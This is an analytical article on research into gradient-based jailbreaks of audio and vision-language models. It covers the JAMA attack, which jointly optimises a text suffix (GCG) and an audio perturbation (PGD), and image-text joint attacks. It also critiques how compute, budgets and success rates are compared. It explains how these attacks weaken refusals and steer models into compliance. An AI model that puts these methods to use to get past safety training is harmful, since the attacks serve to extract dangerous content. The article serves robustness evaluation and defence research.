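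Fang and colleagues report average SNRs between 20.65 and 22.45 decibels, depending on the model, which means the perturbation has roughly a twelfth of the speech's amplitude. In the original SpeechGuard experiments the SNR was above 60 decibels, so the perturbation had less than a thousandth of the speech's amplitude. The attackers in the two papers were allowed to change the audio by very different amounts, which matters when comparing their success rates.

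SNR is only a rough guide to what people hear. It averages over the whole clip, so a perturbation concentrated in a pause may be obvious while one with the same SNR under loud speech goes unnoticed. It also depends on the recording, so the same perturbation has a lower SNR over quiet speech than over loud music, and the measure is useless over silence.

Even when ε is fixed, longer audio gives the attacker more values to adjust. Eight seconds of sound has 128,000, twice as many as four seconds. Krishnan and colleagues found that attacks generally worked better with longer audio. For text, they limit the number of suffix tokens and use up to 64 in their experiments.

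These limits have no common unit, so nobody can say how many suffix tokens are equivalent to a second of sound or a doubling of ε. Comparing them in bits is misleading. Choosing 16 tokens from Qwen2.5-Omni's vocabulary takes about 275 bits, while choosing a perturbation for eight seconds of 16-bit audio, with ε at 0.001, takes about 770,000. By this measure the audio attacker has 2,800 times as many bits to choose, yet Krishnan and colleagues found audio-only attacks consistently weaker than text-only ones.

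Any single budget for a joint attack is therefore a convention. Krishnan and colleagues avoid choosing one by reporting results for a grid of suffix lengths and audio durations.

### Steps, queries, time and FLOPs

Steps are easy to count but hard to compare, because a GCG step takes so many more forward passes than a PGD step.

Another option is to count queries to the target model. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared 11 black-box attacks on text models this way and found that the ranking depended on the query budget. One of the attacks, TAP, uses a second language model to search through rewritten requests. With 5 queries per request to Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests and Best-of-N on 43.5%. With 100 queries, TAP succeeded on 91.5% and Best-of-N on 96.0%.

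Researchers pay for computing time, but the time an attack takes depends on the hardware, the software and how many candidates run at once. Krishnan and colleagues ran their timing comparison on a single H100 graphics processor, so their times can be compared with each other but not with other papers' times. In the *JALMBench* tests, attacks with success rates above 60% typically took at least 100 seconds per request, while some with rates around 40% took about 10 seconds.

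FLOPs don't depend on the hardware. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, use them to compare three kinds of attack on text models. They start from a standard estimate of the cost of one forward pass:

C ≈ 2NL

N is the number of parameters in the model and L is the number of tokens it processes. The 2 is there because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. A backward pass costs about twice as much as a forward pass. With 128 candidates, one step of GCG costs

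C_GCG = (128 + 3) · 2N · L_opt + 2N · L_gen + 2N_J · L_J

The first term is the compute for the search, where L_opt is the length of the request plus the suffix. The 3 is the compute for the gradient, measured in forward passes, with two for the backward pass and one for ranking tokens. The second term is the compute for generating a response of L_gen tokens. The third is the compute for the judge, which has N_J parameters and processes L_J tokens.

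For a model with 7 billion parameters and an input of 100 tokens, one forward pass takes 1.4 trillion FLOPs (1.4 TFLOPs). Each step of the search takes as much compute as 131 such passes, or about 183 TFLOPs, whereas a response of 250 tokens takes 3.5 TFLOPs. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that one optimisation step can take up to about 100 times as much compute as sampling one more response. It also found that sampling many responses per prompt changed the ranking of models by robustness. Evaluators should therefore report how many responses they sampled, even though responses add little to the total compute.

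In an audio language model, L has to include the audio tokens. Eight seconds of sound adds about 200 tokens in Qwen2.5-Omni, which would triple the compute for each pass in this example, and the audio encoder requires additional compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only text models and left multimodal ones to future work.

He and colleagues object to using FLOPs as the only measure of cost. Outsiders can't calculate them for closed models, and two attacks with equal FLOPs may send very different numbers of queries, which providers limit and monitor. Both objections are good for black-box attacks but matter much less for white-box attacks, because the attacker knows the model's size and runs it without a provider.

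### Risk plotted against compute

Ehghaghi and colleagues gave each attack up to ten attempts per request and stopped at the first success. They then plotted a risk-compute curve, which shows, for each limit on attempts, the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded, which they call the risk, against the average FLOPs used per request.

Suppose an attack uses 100 TFLOPs per attempt and succeeds on four of ten requests at the first attempt and on two more at the second. After one attempt, the risk is 40% and the average compute per request is 100 TFLOPs. Only six requests need a second attempt, which raises the risk to 60% and the average compute to 160 TFLOPs. The "compute to 50% risk", the first of two summary measures, is therefore 160 TFLOPs per request. Dividing the total compute by the number of successes instead gives 1,600/6 ≈ 267 TFLOPs per success.

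The other summary measure, average efficiency, is meant to reward attacks that succeed early. Ehghaghi and colleagues define it as the area under the curve divided by the largest average compute. This should give an average risk with no unit, but they report it as risk per TFLOP. The published values must therefore have been divided by compute again, so they are safer to use for ranking attacks than as absolute quantities.

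The main results on model size come from three versions of Qwen2.5, with 200 harmful requests and ten random seeds. The template attack puts the request into ready-made wrappers, and PAIR has a second language model rewrite it after each failure. Each cell gives the compute to 50% risk and then the success rate after ten attempts:

| Model size | GCG | PAIR | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 TFLOPs, 99% | 15.5 TFLOPs, 99% | 8.2 TFLOPs, 99% |
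| 3 billion | 173.7 TFLOPs, 81% | 33.9 TFLOPs, 97% | 13.4 TFLOPs, 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 TFLOPs, 73% | 38.9 TFLOPs, 97% | 22.8 TFLOPs, 94% |

On the largest model, GCG needed almost 18 times as much compute as the template attack to reach 50% risk. Results were similar on a second set of 100 requests, where GCG needed 482.0 TFLOPs and the template attack needed 23.2, though the two sets share some requests.

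Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models are much better protected against GCG but hardly better protected against templates. However, a model 15 times larger takes about 15 times as much compute to run, so much of the 20-fold rise in the compute GCG needs would have happened even if the larger model were no harder to attack. The fall in GCG's success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model is harder to attack.

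The rise in the template attack's compute is also hard to interpret, because the totals include the judge, which has 8 billion parameters whatever the size of the target. By the formula, even ten long responses from the smallest model would take only about 3.2 TFLOPs, so the judge must account for most of the 8.2 TFLOPs in the table. The 2.8-fold rise from the smallest model to the largest therefore understates how much the target's own compute grew.

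Ten attempts is also a very short search for GCG. Each step replaces one token, so ten steps can change at most half of the 20-token suffix that Ehghaghi and colleagues used. Krishnan and colleagues ran 1,000 steps. The first attempt uses the starting suffix, before GCG has replaced anything. On the smallest model, 20 TFLOPs is enough compute for fewer than two steps, so that low figure partly reflects a model that complies with little or no attack. GCG never reached 50% risk on Qwen3-4B, but it might have with a longer search.

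Which model is easier to attack depends on the attack method. Extra safety training cut PAIR's success rate on Qwen3-4B from 98% to 75%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. An evaluator who tried only PAIR would have concluded that the training had made the model safer.

All these figures also depend on an automatic judge. In one example in the paper, PAIR gradually turned a request about pirated downloads into a harmless question about sharing open-source software. The model answered it, and the judge counted the answer as a successful attack.

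### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates: the rates must be estimates of comparable quantities, and each must be an accurate estimate. For two gradient-based attacks, this means keeping the following the same:

- the version of the model, its system prompt and the way it chooses tokens
- the test requests, and whether each attack optimises for every request separately or has to work on new ones
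- the judge, its threshold and the number of responses per request, with people checking a sample of responses to each attack
- the limits on ε, audio duration and suffix length, for whichever inputs both attacks change
- the total compute, including restarts and failed runs, and preferably the whole curve instead of one point
- the number of random seeds

The success rate with no attack should appear next to both results.

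A comparison between a joint attack and a single-modality attack can't fully meet the condition on limits, because the joint attack can change a second input, but it can still match compute. Krishnan and colleagues matched steps instead, running JAMA, GCG and PGD for 1,000 steps each. Each JAMA step includes both a GCG update and a PGD update, so JAMA used more FLOPs than either one alone. A stricter test would let GCG and PGD use as many FLOPs as JAMA, by running more steps or restarting from new starting points.

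## How are text and audio optimised at the same time?

JAMA runs a PGD step on the sound and a GCG step on the text in one loop, with the same loss guiding both. Krishnan and colleagues use the averaged loss of a universal attack, with a suffix added:

L_joint(S, δ) = (1/Q) Σᵢ L(yᵢ | qᵢ, S, x + δ)

All the requests share one suffix S, one perturbation δ and one base sound x. The base sound was a music performance, an audiobook reading or one of two telephone conversations, depending on the experiment. Each search used eight requests drawn at random from the first 40 in AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

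### One step of the search

The perturbation starts as random noise between −ε and ε. The search then repeats four operations 1,000 times:

1. Run the model on all eight requests with the current suffix and sound, and average the losses.
2. Compute the gradient with respect to the perturbation, take one normalised PGD step and clip the result to the limit.
3. Use the gradient for the suffix tokens to shortlist 16 replacements at each position, and build 32 candidate suffixes that each change one token.
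4. Score every candidate on all eight requests together with the updated sound, and keep the candidate with the lowest average loss.

The attack returns the suffix and perturbation from the step with the lowest joint loss. Both have to come from the same step, because a suffix from step 400 might work badly with a perturbation from step 900.

The two searches influence each other only through the loss. The audio gradient depends on the current suffix, so it shows which changes to the audio would help when combined with that suffix. The text search scores candidate suffixes using the updated audio, so it may keep one that would do worse without that audio.

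An invented example extends the toy GCG step from earlier. The attacker now averages over two requests and adds a sound:

| Candidate | Average loss without sound | Request 1 with sound | Request 2 with sound | Average loss with sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaf seven | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| river seven | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| lamp river | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

GCG alone would keep "lamp river", but JAMA keeps "river seven" because "river seven" has a better average across the requests. "Lamp river" is still the best candidate for request 1, but it does very badly on request 2.

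JAMA counts as simultaneous because it updates both inputs at every step, although it updates the audio before the text. *JECA^2* (2026), an attack on models that take images and text, uses the same order but calls it alternating. It also warns that updating both inputs simultaneously can cause instability, because each depends on the other. In JAMA, for instance, a new token could undo the benefit of many small audio changes that PGD had fitted to the old suffix. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds a loss term that JAMA lacks to another image-and-text attack. The term is meant to align the two gradients so that the perturbations reinforce each other.

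### Where the computation goes

If one backward pass per request supplies both the text and audio gradients, a JAMA step on eight requests takes 264 forward and 8 backward passes, the same as a GCG step. Scoring the candidates takes 256 of the forward passes, which is about 91% of the computation (256/280) if each backward pass counts as two forward passes.

Each pass processes more tokens than in GCG alone because it includes the sound. Suppose the model has 7 billion parameters and the request, suffix and target opening total 50 tokens. Scoring then takes an estimated 179 TFLOPs per step without sound, using C ≈ 2NL. Eight seconds of sound adds about 200 tokens, which raises this to 896 TFLOPs, not counting the audio encoder. The gradient passes take only 84 TFLOPs. SAMA, the team's scheme that needs less compute, therefore leaves the sound out of the text search.

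### The loss falls quickly, then slowly

Krishnan and colleagues plotted the lowest loss that GCG, PGD and JAMA had reached by each step on Qwen2.5 Omni. GCG's curve drops sharply and flattens within a few hundred steps, while PGD's falls more slowly and steadily. JAMA's curve looks like GCG's at first and like PGD's later, which gave the team the idea for SAMA.

Their explanation is that the discrete text is easier to optimise, so the search improves the suffix first. But plotting the results by step also favours GCG, because each GCG step takes 33 times as many forward passes as a PGD step. GCG's early lead would look much smaller on a plot against computation, and might disappear.

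A curve of the lowest loss so far can never rise, so it also doesn't show setbacks. If a new token made the sound less effective and the loss took 50 steps to recover, the curve would stay flat. The plot therefore can't show whether JAMA has the instability described in *JECA^2*.

### Can the two gradients share a scale?

The gradients changed in a similar order. Krishnan and colleagues compared them using what they call the gradient energy ratio:

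ρ = (‖∇_S L_joint‖₂ / N_s) / (‖∇_δ L_joint‖₂ / N_a)

The numerator is the length of the gradient for the suffix's token embeddings, divided by the number of text dimensions, N_s. The denominator is the same quantity for the audio perturbation, with N_a dimensions. Energy usually means the squared length, but the formula doesn't square it. The text gradient was larger early in the search, and its relative size then declined.

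The ratio has the advantage of cancelling any shrinkage the two gradients share, since both tend to shrink as the target response becomes more probable. However, a falling ratio doesn't show whether the text gradient shrank or the audio gradient grew.

The size of the ratio ρ is harder to interpret because the two gradients have different units. The audio gradient is the change in loss per unit of amplitude, and the text gradient is the change in loss per unit of an embedding coordinate. If the software stored audio samples as whole numbers up to 32,768 instead of fractions up to 1, the audio gradient would be 32,768 times smaller and ρ would be 32,768 times larger, but the attack would be the same.

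Dividing by the number of dimensions doesn't solve this, and it adds a bias. If a typical entry has size g, a gradient with N entries has a length of about g√N, and dividing by N leaves g/√N. Making the clip four times as long would therefore double ρ, even if the typical entry stayed the same size. Units and dimensions don't change during a run, so the decline in the ratio is meaningful, but whether it starts above or below 1 isn't, so it can't show that text "dominates" early on.

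Text and audio updates can be compared by the change in loss that each should produce. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) showed in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, for small perturbations in which no entry changes by more than ε, the largest possible change in loss is approximately ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. In the earlier PGD example, where the gradient was (−2, 1, 2) and ε was 0.005, the whole allowed perturbation could change the loss by about 0.025, compared with 0.009 for one unclipped step. For text, Ebrahimi and colleagues' swap estimate is also a predicted change in loss, which was −0.9 for the most promising swap in the GCG example.

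Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that their predictions closely matched experiments on image classifiers, but the predictions for text are much less reliable, as the toy GCG step showed. The text gradient can also stay large when no single swap would help.

A researcher could avoid these problems by measuring the joint loss before the audio update, between the two updates and after the text update. The differences would show how much each input contributed to each step. Krishnan and colleagues do not report this measurement. The claim that JAMA improves text first and audio later therefore rests on the shape of the loss curves and the trend in the ratio, which are consistent with the claim but do not separate the two contributions.

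### Four groups of inputs inside the model

The team also examined how the finished suffix and sound affect the model's internal state. They ran requests with neither perturbation, with only the suffix, with only the perturbed sound, and with both. For each input, they recorded the last-layer representation, the vector from which the model computes its next token.

They plotted these vectors with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that near neighbours stay close. When the suffix and the sound were both long, the four conditions formed separate groups. Settings with wider separation also had higher success rates. On Qwen2.5 Omni, for example, one setting had a 79% success rate, while another with less separation had 49%.

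Such plots are weak evidence on their own. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that any well-clustered t-SNE plot could also have come from data whose clusters barely differ. They built a weakly clustered version of a dataset of measurements from 2,638 cells, and it produced essentially the same plot as the real data. *TERM* (2026), a study of jailbreak defences for text models, explicitly treats its own t-SNE plots as qualitative.

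Krishnan and colleagues therefore also trained a linear classifier to tell the four conditions apart. It was almost always right with the full vectors. They then reduced the vectors to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Accuracy was still high in every case and reached 99% for one model, against 25% for guessing. The two-dimensional result is more convincing because a linear classifier with thousands of dimensions can often separate groups that differ only by chance.

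The groups are real, but they may have little to do with jailbreaking. JAMA adds the same suffix and the same sound to every request, so each addition probably shifts the representation in a similar way. Applying neither shift, either one or both would produce four groups at the corners of a parallelogram, which needs only two dimensions. A recording of birdsong and a harmless suffix asking for an answer in French might produce the same pattern. The team reports no test with random suffixes and random noise of the same size, which would show how much of the separation comes from the optimisation.

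The paper also doesn't specify whether the music was still playing in the inputs without an audio perturbation (δ = 0). If it wasn't, the classifier may have been partly detecting the presence of music.

### A larger shift, but a weaker attack

In every model that Krishnan and colleagues compared, the sound moved the average representation further from the benign group than the suffix did. They call this surprising because audio-only attacks succeeded less often than text-only ones. They suggest that audio attacks are weak because the speech encoder dampens the perturbation, but that makes the larger shift hard to explain unless the music itself caused much of it.

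Part of the puzzle arises because the distances and the success rates come from different attacks. The distances are for JAMA's audio with its suffix removed, whereas the success rates are for audio that PGD optimised without a suffix. JAMA did not optimise its audio to work alone, so there is no reason to expect the two to behave alike.

The direction of a shift may also matter more than its size. Suppose the first of a representation's two coordinates measures movement from refusal towards compliance. A suffix shifts the representation by (2, 0) and a sound shifts it by (1, 4). The sound moves it about twice as far but makes half as much progress towards compliance. If the shifts add up, the joint input moves it by (3, 4), which is further towards compliance than either alone. The resulting point is also closer to the audio-only point than to the text-only point, a pattern that Krishnan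 and colleagues observed at their weaker settings.

Research on images and text supports this distinction. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, studied three models that accept both. They drew a line from the average representation of refused harmful requests to that of successful jailbreaks, then measured how far adding an image moved each input along it:

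s(x) = (h(x) − h(x′)) · d

Here h(x) is the representation of the request with the image, h(x′) is the representation without it, and d is a vector of length 1 pointing from refusal to jailbreak. In the middle and deep layers, movement along d was a larger share of total movement for successful jailbreaks than for refused requests, and it was near zero for harmless inputs. This held for ordinary harmful images and for attacks, including a gradient-based one. Wei and colleagues made the models safer by removing the movement along d while the models were running, which suggests that the direction affects refusal. The same measurement on JAMA's text-only and audio-only inputs would show whether the large shift from the sound is mostly irrelevant to refusal.

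### Why some joint attacks still fail

Krishnan and colleagues found no clear separation between the joint attacks that succeeded and those that failed, so reaching the region that joint attacks occupy isn't enough to make the model comply. This weakens their conclusion that successful attacks work because they lie far from the benign inputs.

They suggest that the difference between success and failure "resides in a non-linear space". Their evidence is thin, since t-SNE is itself non-linear and the classifiers they describe sort the four conditions rather than successes and failures. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested the idea more directly on five text models in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They trained linear and non-linear classifiers to predict from a prompt's representation whether a jailbreak would succeed, using 10,800 attempts with 35 attack methods. Accuracy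 was above 80% for three models and at least about 70% for the other two, on data where guessing gives 50%. When they changed the representations to make a classifier predict success or failure, the changes based on non-linear classifiers had larger and more reliable effects on the model's behaviour.

This makes the non-linear explanation plausible, though the linear classifiers also worked fairly well. Kirch and colleagues found that classifiers often failed on attack methods missing from their training data, sometimes doing worse than guessing. A classifier trained on other jailbreaks might therefore be unreliable on JAMA.

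The choice of layer could also matter. Wei and colleagues separated refusals from jailbreaks almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers, whereas Krishnan and colleagues looked only at the last layer. If Krishnan and colleagues took their vectors from the end of the prompt, those vectors mainly determine the first word of the answer. A failed attack that begins with agreement but gives no real help would look much like a success in those vectors.

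Krishnan and colleagues conclude that text and audio perturbations act on "partially independent jailbreak spaces". Separate groups of representations can't establish this, because a text and an audio perturbation can produce different representations and still weaken refusal in the same way. Research on the refusal direction, which controls whether a model refuses and lies in its internal state, suggests that this could happen. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports a finding by Arditi and colleagues that GCG suffixes succeed by suppressing this direction in text models. Sound may affect it too. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026), Qwen2-Audio's average position along the refusal direction was +0.42 for neutral speech and −0.31 for panicked speech. The paper presents this result as a source of hypotheses because other explanations are possible, and the result concerns tone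 of voice, not optimised noise.

Activation patching could test whether JAMA's two perturbations share a mechanism. In this method, a researcher replaces some activations in one run with those from a reference run and checks whether the output changes (*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, 2026). It works best when the tokens in the two runs line up. The original and perturbed versions of a sound would meet this condition because they have the same length, as would an optimised suffix and a neutral one with the same number of tokens. If restoring the activations along the refusal direction cancelled the effect of the suffix but not that of the sound, that would directly support the claim that the mechanisms are partly independent.

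## Does attacking both modalities work better than attacking one?

In Krishnan and colleagues' tests, JAMA usually succeeded more often than an attack on text or audio alone. The size of the advantage depended heavily on the model and on the lengths of the suffix and the sound. Their comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from optimising a second input, because JAMA also uses more computation and plays a sound where the text-only attack has silence. Studies of attacks on images and text include some of the missing controls, and they suggest that attacking both inputs brings a real but fairly modest gain.

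### Where JAMA had room to improve

Krishnan and colleagues ran GCG alone, PGD alone and JAMA on four models, using a grid of suffix lengths and audio durations and four base sounds. The success rates come from the 480 test requests and five seeds, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. Audio alone was weaker than text alone. The text-only rates varied so much that some models left JAMA almost no room to do better:

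| Model | Text-only success rate | Largest possible gain | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 Audio | 90.9% | 9.1 points | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 Omni | 59% | 41 points | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3N | 3% | 97 points | 33 |

On Qwen2.5 Omni, one joint setting reached 79%, 20 points above the text-only rate, a gap far larger than the sampling error from 480 requests. Krishnan and colleagues report that the best joint settings "considerably outperform" the single-modality attacks on every model except Gemma 3N, whatever the base sound. On Qwen2 Audio, however, the improvement over the 90.9% rate can't be more than 9.1 points. On Gemma 3N, JAMA did well only when the base sound was music, so the result may not hold for other sounds.

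The audio-only attack was weak partly because the team set a tight limit on ε and used one perturbation for all requests. With a looser limit and a new perturbation for each request, Fang and colleagues' audio-only attack reached 65% on Qwen2.5-Omni. Under those conditions, a joint attack would have had a much stronger audio-only attack to beat.

### Why "20 times" says little

According to the full text of the paper, JAMA succeeds 1.5 to 20 times as often as single-modality attacks. An earlier abstract gave a range of 1.5 to 10 times, and *Joint Audio-Text Jailbreak*, a vulnerability entry from Promptfoo, which makes AI testing tools, repeats the maximum of 10.

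Ratios become unstable when the baseline is close to zero. A 3% success rate on 480 requests is about 14 successes. Suppose a joint attack succeeded on 288 requests, or 60%:

| Text-only successes | Ratio | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 41 | 58.5 points |
| 14 | 21 | 57.1 points |
| 28 | 10 | 54.2 points |

A few judging errors or an unlucky seed could easily halve or double such a small baseline. That would change the ratio by a factor of two but hardly change the gain in points, so a rise from "10 times" to "20 times" needn't mean that the joint attack became much stronger.

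The lower end of the range, 1.5 times, is impossible when the baseline attack already works 90.9% of the time, as it does on Qwen2 Audio, because the success rate would exceed 100%. The range must therefore leave out Qwen2 Audio or compare JAMA with a weaker baseline there, such as a shorter suffix or audio alone. Showing the two success rates side by side is more useful to readers than giving either a ratio or a difference.

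### How the team found settings where JAMA helps

According to an appendix on failed experiments, JAMA at first gave little or no improvement on Qwen2 Audio and Gemma 3N, so the team adjusted its settings. They suspected that the suffix was overpowering the audio on Qwen2 Audio, and after they shortened it, JAMA began to beat the single-modality attacks. On Gemma 3N, no suffix length gave meaningful success rates until they also varied the audio length. They concluded that combining text and audio attacks helps more when each is less effective alone.

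The joint gain therefore depends partly on how tightly each input is limited, and joint testing matters more for some models than for others. GCG alone was enough to expose Qwen2 Audio, given a suitable suffix. On Gemma 3N, an evaluator who tested only text would have found a 3% success rate and missed most of the weakness that the suffix and the music exposed together.

Choosing the best setting from a grid also favours JAMA slightly, because the grid contains more joint settings than text-only or audio-only ones. Suppose every setting had a true success rate of 50%, and each measurement had a standard error of 3.5 points. The best of twelve joint settings would then score about 56% on average, and the best of three text-only settings about 53%. A bias of about 3 points couldn't explain the 20-point gain on Qwen2.5 Omni, but it could account for much of a small gain.

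### Extra computation and a thin text search

Krishnan and colleagues compared the attacks at equal numbers of steps rather than equal computation. Adding eight seconds of audio makes scoring the candidates take an estimated five times as much computation, so GCG alone could have run about 5,000 steps with the computation JAMA used for 1,000.

Running GCG for more steps might not have helped much, since its loss on Qwen2.5 Omni flattened within a few hundred steps. Testing more candidates at each step seems more promising. A 64-token suffix with 16 shortlisted replacements per position allows 1,024 possible swaps, and each step tested only 32. Zou and colleagues tested 512 per step. With the computation that JAMA used, the text-only attack could have tested about 160 per step or restarted several times from different suffixes.

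JAMA's text search was just as narrow as GCG's, but JAMA could also adjust the audio to make up for a poor suffix. A better text search might therefore raise the text-only success rate more than the joint rate. Because GCG's search was so narrow, its 3% success rate on Gemma 3N is only weak evidence that the model resists text attacks.

In black-box text attacks, a more elaborate method may gain little when query limits are equal. When He and colleagues allowed up to 100 queries per request, Best-of-N averaged 81.3% across five models and beat six of the seven attacks that use a second language model to search for prompts. Those attacks are very different from JAMA, so we can't use the result to predict how matching computation would affect JAMA's lead, but it is a reason to run that comparison.

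### Would any sound have helped?

JAMA adds a sound to the text-only attack and optimises that sound. The grid has no setting that pairs a suffix with an unoptimised sound, so its results don't separate the effect of adding a sound from the effect of optimising it.

Adding silence or random noise to a typed harmful question can change how often a model gives a harmful answer. In *Audio Is the Achilles’ Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) sent 350 such questions to four open audio models, first without audio and then with 2 to 14 seconds of silence or noise. They counted a question as a success if Llama Guard 3 flagged any of five generated answers. Qwen-Audio's success rate was 19.7% without audio, and adding sound raised it by up to 32.6 points, to about 52%. On Qwen2-Audio, one of the models in the JAMA tests, the rate was 21% without audio and ranged from roughly 18% to 32% with it.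 Silence affected both Qwen models but had only a slight effect on the two versions of SALMONN.

The effect would probably be smaller in the JAMA tests, because Krishnan and colleagues scored only one answer per request. If the chance of a harmful answer rose from 5% to 10%, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in five independent tries would rise from 23% to 41%, an increase of 18 points instead of 5.

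Yang and colleagues also found that silence and noise moved Qwen2-Audio's internal representations to a new location. This finding adds to the doubts about JAMA's four separate groups of representations.

*When Silence Matters* (2025) found that irrelevant audio also made audio language models less accurate on ordinary reasoning problems that they could solve from the text alone. Even silence interfered, and the effect grew with the length of the silence and with the length and loudness of the noise.

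Not every model or task shows this effect. In the early trials by Krishnan and colleagues, plain noise made no difference to models such as Gemini. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (Chen and Ghadiyaram, 2026) found that random noise changed Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about videos by only 0.3 points, and random speech by 0.4. But those questions are harmless, so the experiment doesn't show whether noise weakens refusals.

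A suitable control for JAMA would run GCG with the base sound left unaltered. The text search could then adapt to the sound, and each step would take almost as much computation as a JAMA step, because scoring the candidates takes most of the computation. On Qwen2.5 Omni, the text-only attack succeeded on 59% of requests and one setting of the joint attack on 79%. If this control reached a hypothetical 70%, 11 of the 20 points would come from the presence of the sound and the extra computation, and the other 9 from optimising the sound.

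### Images and text: closer comparisons

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models*, had already combined PGD and GCG to attack MiniGPT-4, an early model that takes images and text. They optimised one image and one 20-token suffix on 66 requests, then tested them on 100 others, with people judging the responses.

Their joint attack has two objectives. It first optimises the image to make the model produce hateful sentences, and then optimises image and suffix together to make the model agree to requests. The team also tested versions that leave out one objective or one modality, which gives a cleaner comparison than the headline result:

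| What the attack changes | Objective | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 37% |
| Text | agreement | 50% |
| Image | hateful sentences | 64% |
| Image | agreement | 83% |
| Image | both | 89% |
| Image and text | agreement | 92% |
| Image and text | both | 96% |

The headline comparison, 96% against 83%, changes both the objective and the number of modalities. With the objective held fixed, adding text raises the success rate by 9 points for one objective (83% to 92%) and 7 for the other (89% to 96%). The paper's prose gives 88% where its table has 89%, which would make the second gain 8 points. Both gains are positive, but with only 100 requests, each is about as large as its 95% margin of error if the samples are independent. Because the attacks were tested on the same requests, a request-by-request comparison could be more precise.

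Images were a much stronger attack than text here, whereas Krishnan and colleagues found that text was stronger than audio. One reason may be that the image started as random noise and didn't have to stay close to any original picture, while JAMA's audio perturbation was tightly limited. The text search also succeeded on only 68% of the 66 requests it was optimised on, so it was weak even before the team tried it on new requests.

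A second test used 40 requests in four categories, with five responses to each. The joint attack beat the image-only attack that used hateful sentences in three categories, but did worse in the category on threats to humanity (46.7% against 60.0%). Wang, Ji and colleagues attribute this to wording, because most of those requests were questions and the attack's training requests were instructions. The difference may be mostly chance. The rates in this category are all multiples of one fifteenth, which fits three requests with five responses each and would make the difference two responses out of 15.

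### More room to optimise, or a different kind of input?

A joint attack has more values to adjust than an attack on one input, so it might do better for that reason alone. Wang, Ji and colleagues tested this by replacing the suffix with a second optimised image. Each image takes up 32 tokens in MiniGPT-4 and the suffix only 20, so the two-image attack had more tokens to work with. It also had many more values to adjust, because pixels can change by small amounts. It did worse in every category:

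| Request category | Two images | Image and text |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 78.5% | 87.7% |
| Disinformation | 68.9% | 95.6% |
| Violence and crime | 85.3% | 98.7% |
| Threats to humanity | 6.7% | 46.7% |

This is good evidence that extra room to optimise would not by itself have produced the same gain, but it doesn't quite prove that text and images have complementary weaknesses. MiniGPT-4 learned from single images paired with text, so two images were an unfamiliar input, and the model often repeated its agreement or stopped right after agreeing. Some of the two-image attack's failures may therefore come from the unfamiliar format.

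The team also measured the loss just before and after the text updates, which Krishnan and colleagues did not report for JAMA. The text updates were still lowering the loss late in the search. But GCG chooses replacements by their loss on the current batch of requests, so some of the drop on that batch is expected even if the suffix does not help with new requests. The higher success rates on new requests are better evidence that the suffix contributed.

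Optimising the image together with a text suffix may also have made the image more effective on its own. When the team removed the suffix and paired the image with 1,225 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, 77% of the continuations were toxic by one automatic measure. The rates were 72% and 67% for two images optimised without a suffix, and 34% with no image attack. However, the image from the joint attack was optimised for both objectives and the other two for only one each, which could explain the difference just as well.

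### A shorter suffix with an image

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Align is not Enough*, compared joint and single-modality attacks on two other image-and-text models. They optimised on 25 requests and averaged the results over three random sets of 100 others. Each cell gives the success rate by GPT-4's judgement first and by a list of refusal phrases second:

| Model | Text only, 20 tokens | Image only | Both, 10 tokens |
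|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 75% / 92% | 46% / 56% | 80% / 88% |
| MiniGPT-v2-7B | 77% / 88% | 66% / 90% | 85% / 95% |

On LLaVA-7B, the joint attack is 5 points ahead of the text-only attack when scored by GPT-4, but 4 points behind when scored by the phrase list. GPT-4's scores are more meaningful, but a 5-point lead is small for test sets of this size. The 8-point lead on MiniGPT-v2 is a little more convincing, and there both scoring methods rank the attacks in the same order.

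The joint attack achieved this with a suffix half as long. Its settings also imply half as many candidate evaluations, 128,000 (128 in each of 1,000 suffix updates) against 256,000 for GCG alone (512 in each of 500). A narrower text search therefore doesn't explain the text-only attack's weaker result. But the joint attack also spent computation on the image, so total computation wasn't matched.

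Without image optimisation, the success rate of the team's method on LLaVA-7B fell from 80% to 10%. Removing the suffix optimisation lowered it only to 70%. The 10-token suffix therefore did little by itself, and most of the strength came from the image. GCG, which attacks only the text, had reached 75% with 20 tokens, so the gap between 10% and 80% exaggerates the joint attack's advantage over text alone. As with JAMA on Qwen2 Audio, the apparent gain depends on how long a suffix the text-only attack may use.

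Attacking both modalities had a clearer benefit when the same perturbations, made on LLaVA-7B, were used on other models. On MiniGPT-v2, the version without image optimisation succeeded on 25% of requests, the version without suffix optimisation on 15%, and the full attack on 55%. On MiniGPT-4, the rates were 32%, 27% and 64%. On both models, the full attack's success rate was higher than the other two combined, which suggests that image and suffix can reinforce each other. These single-modality versions were weak, though. The separate 20-token GCG attack from LLaVA-7B reached 50% on MiniGPT-v2.

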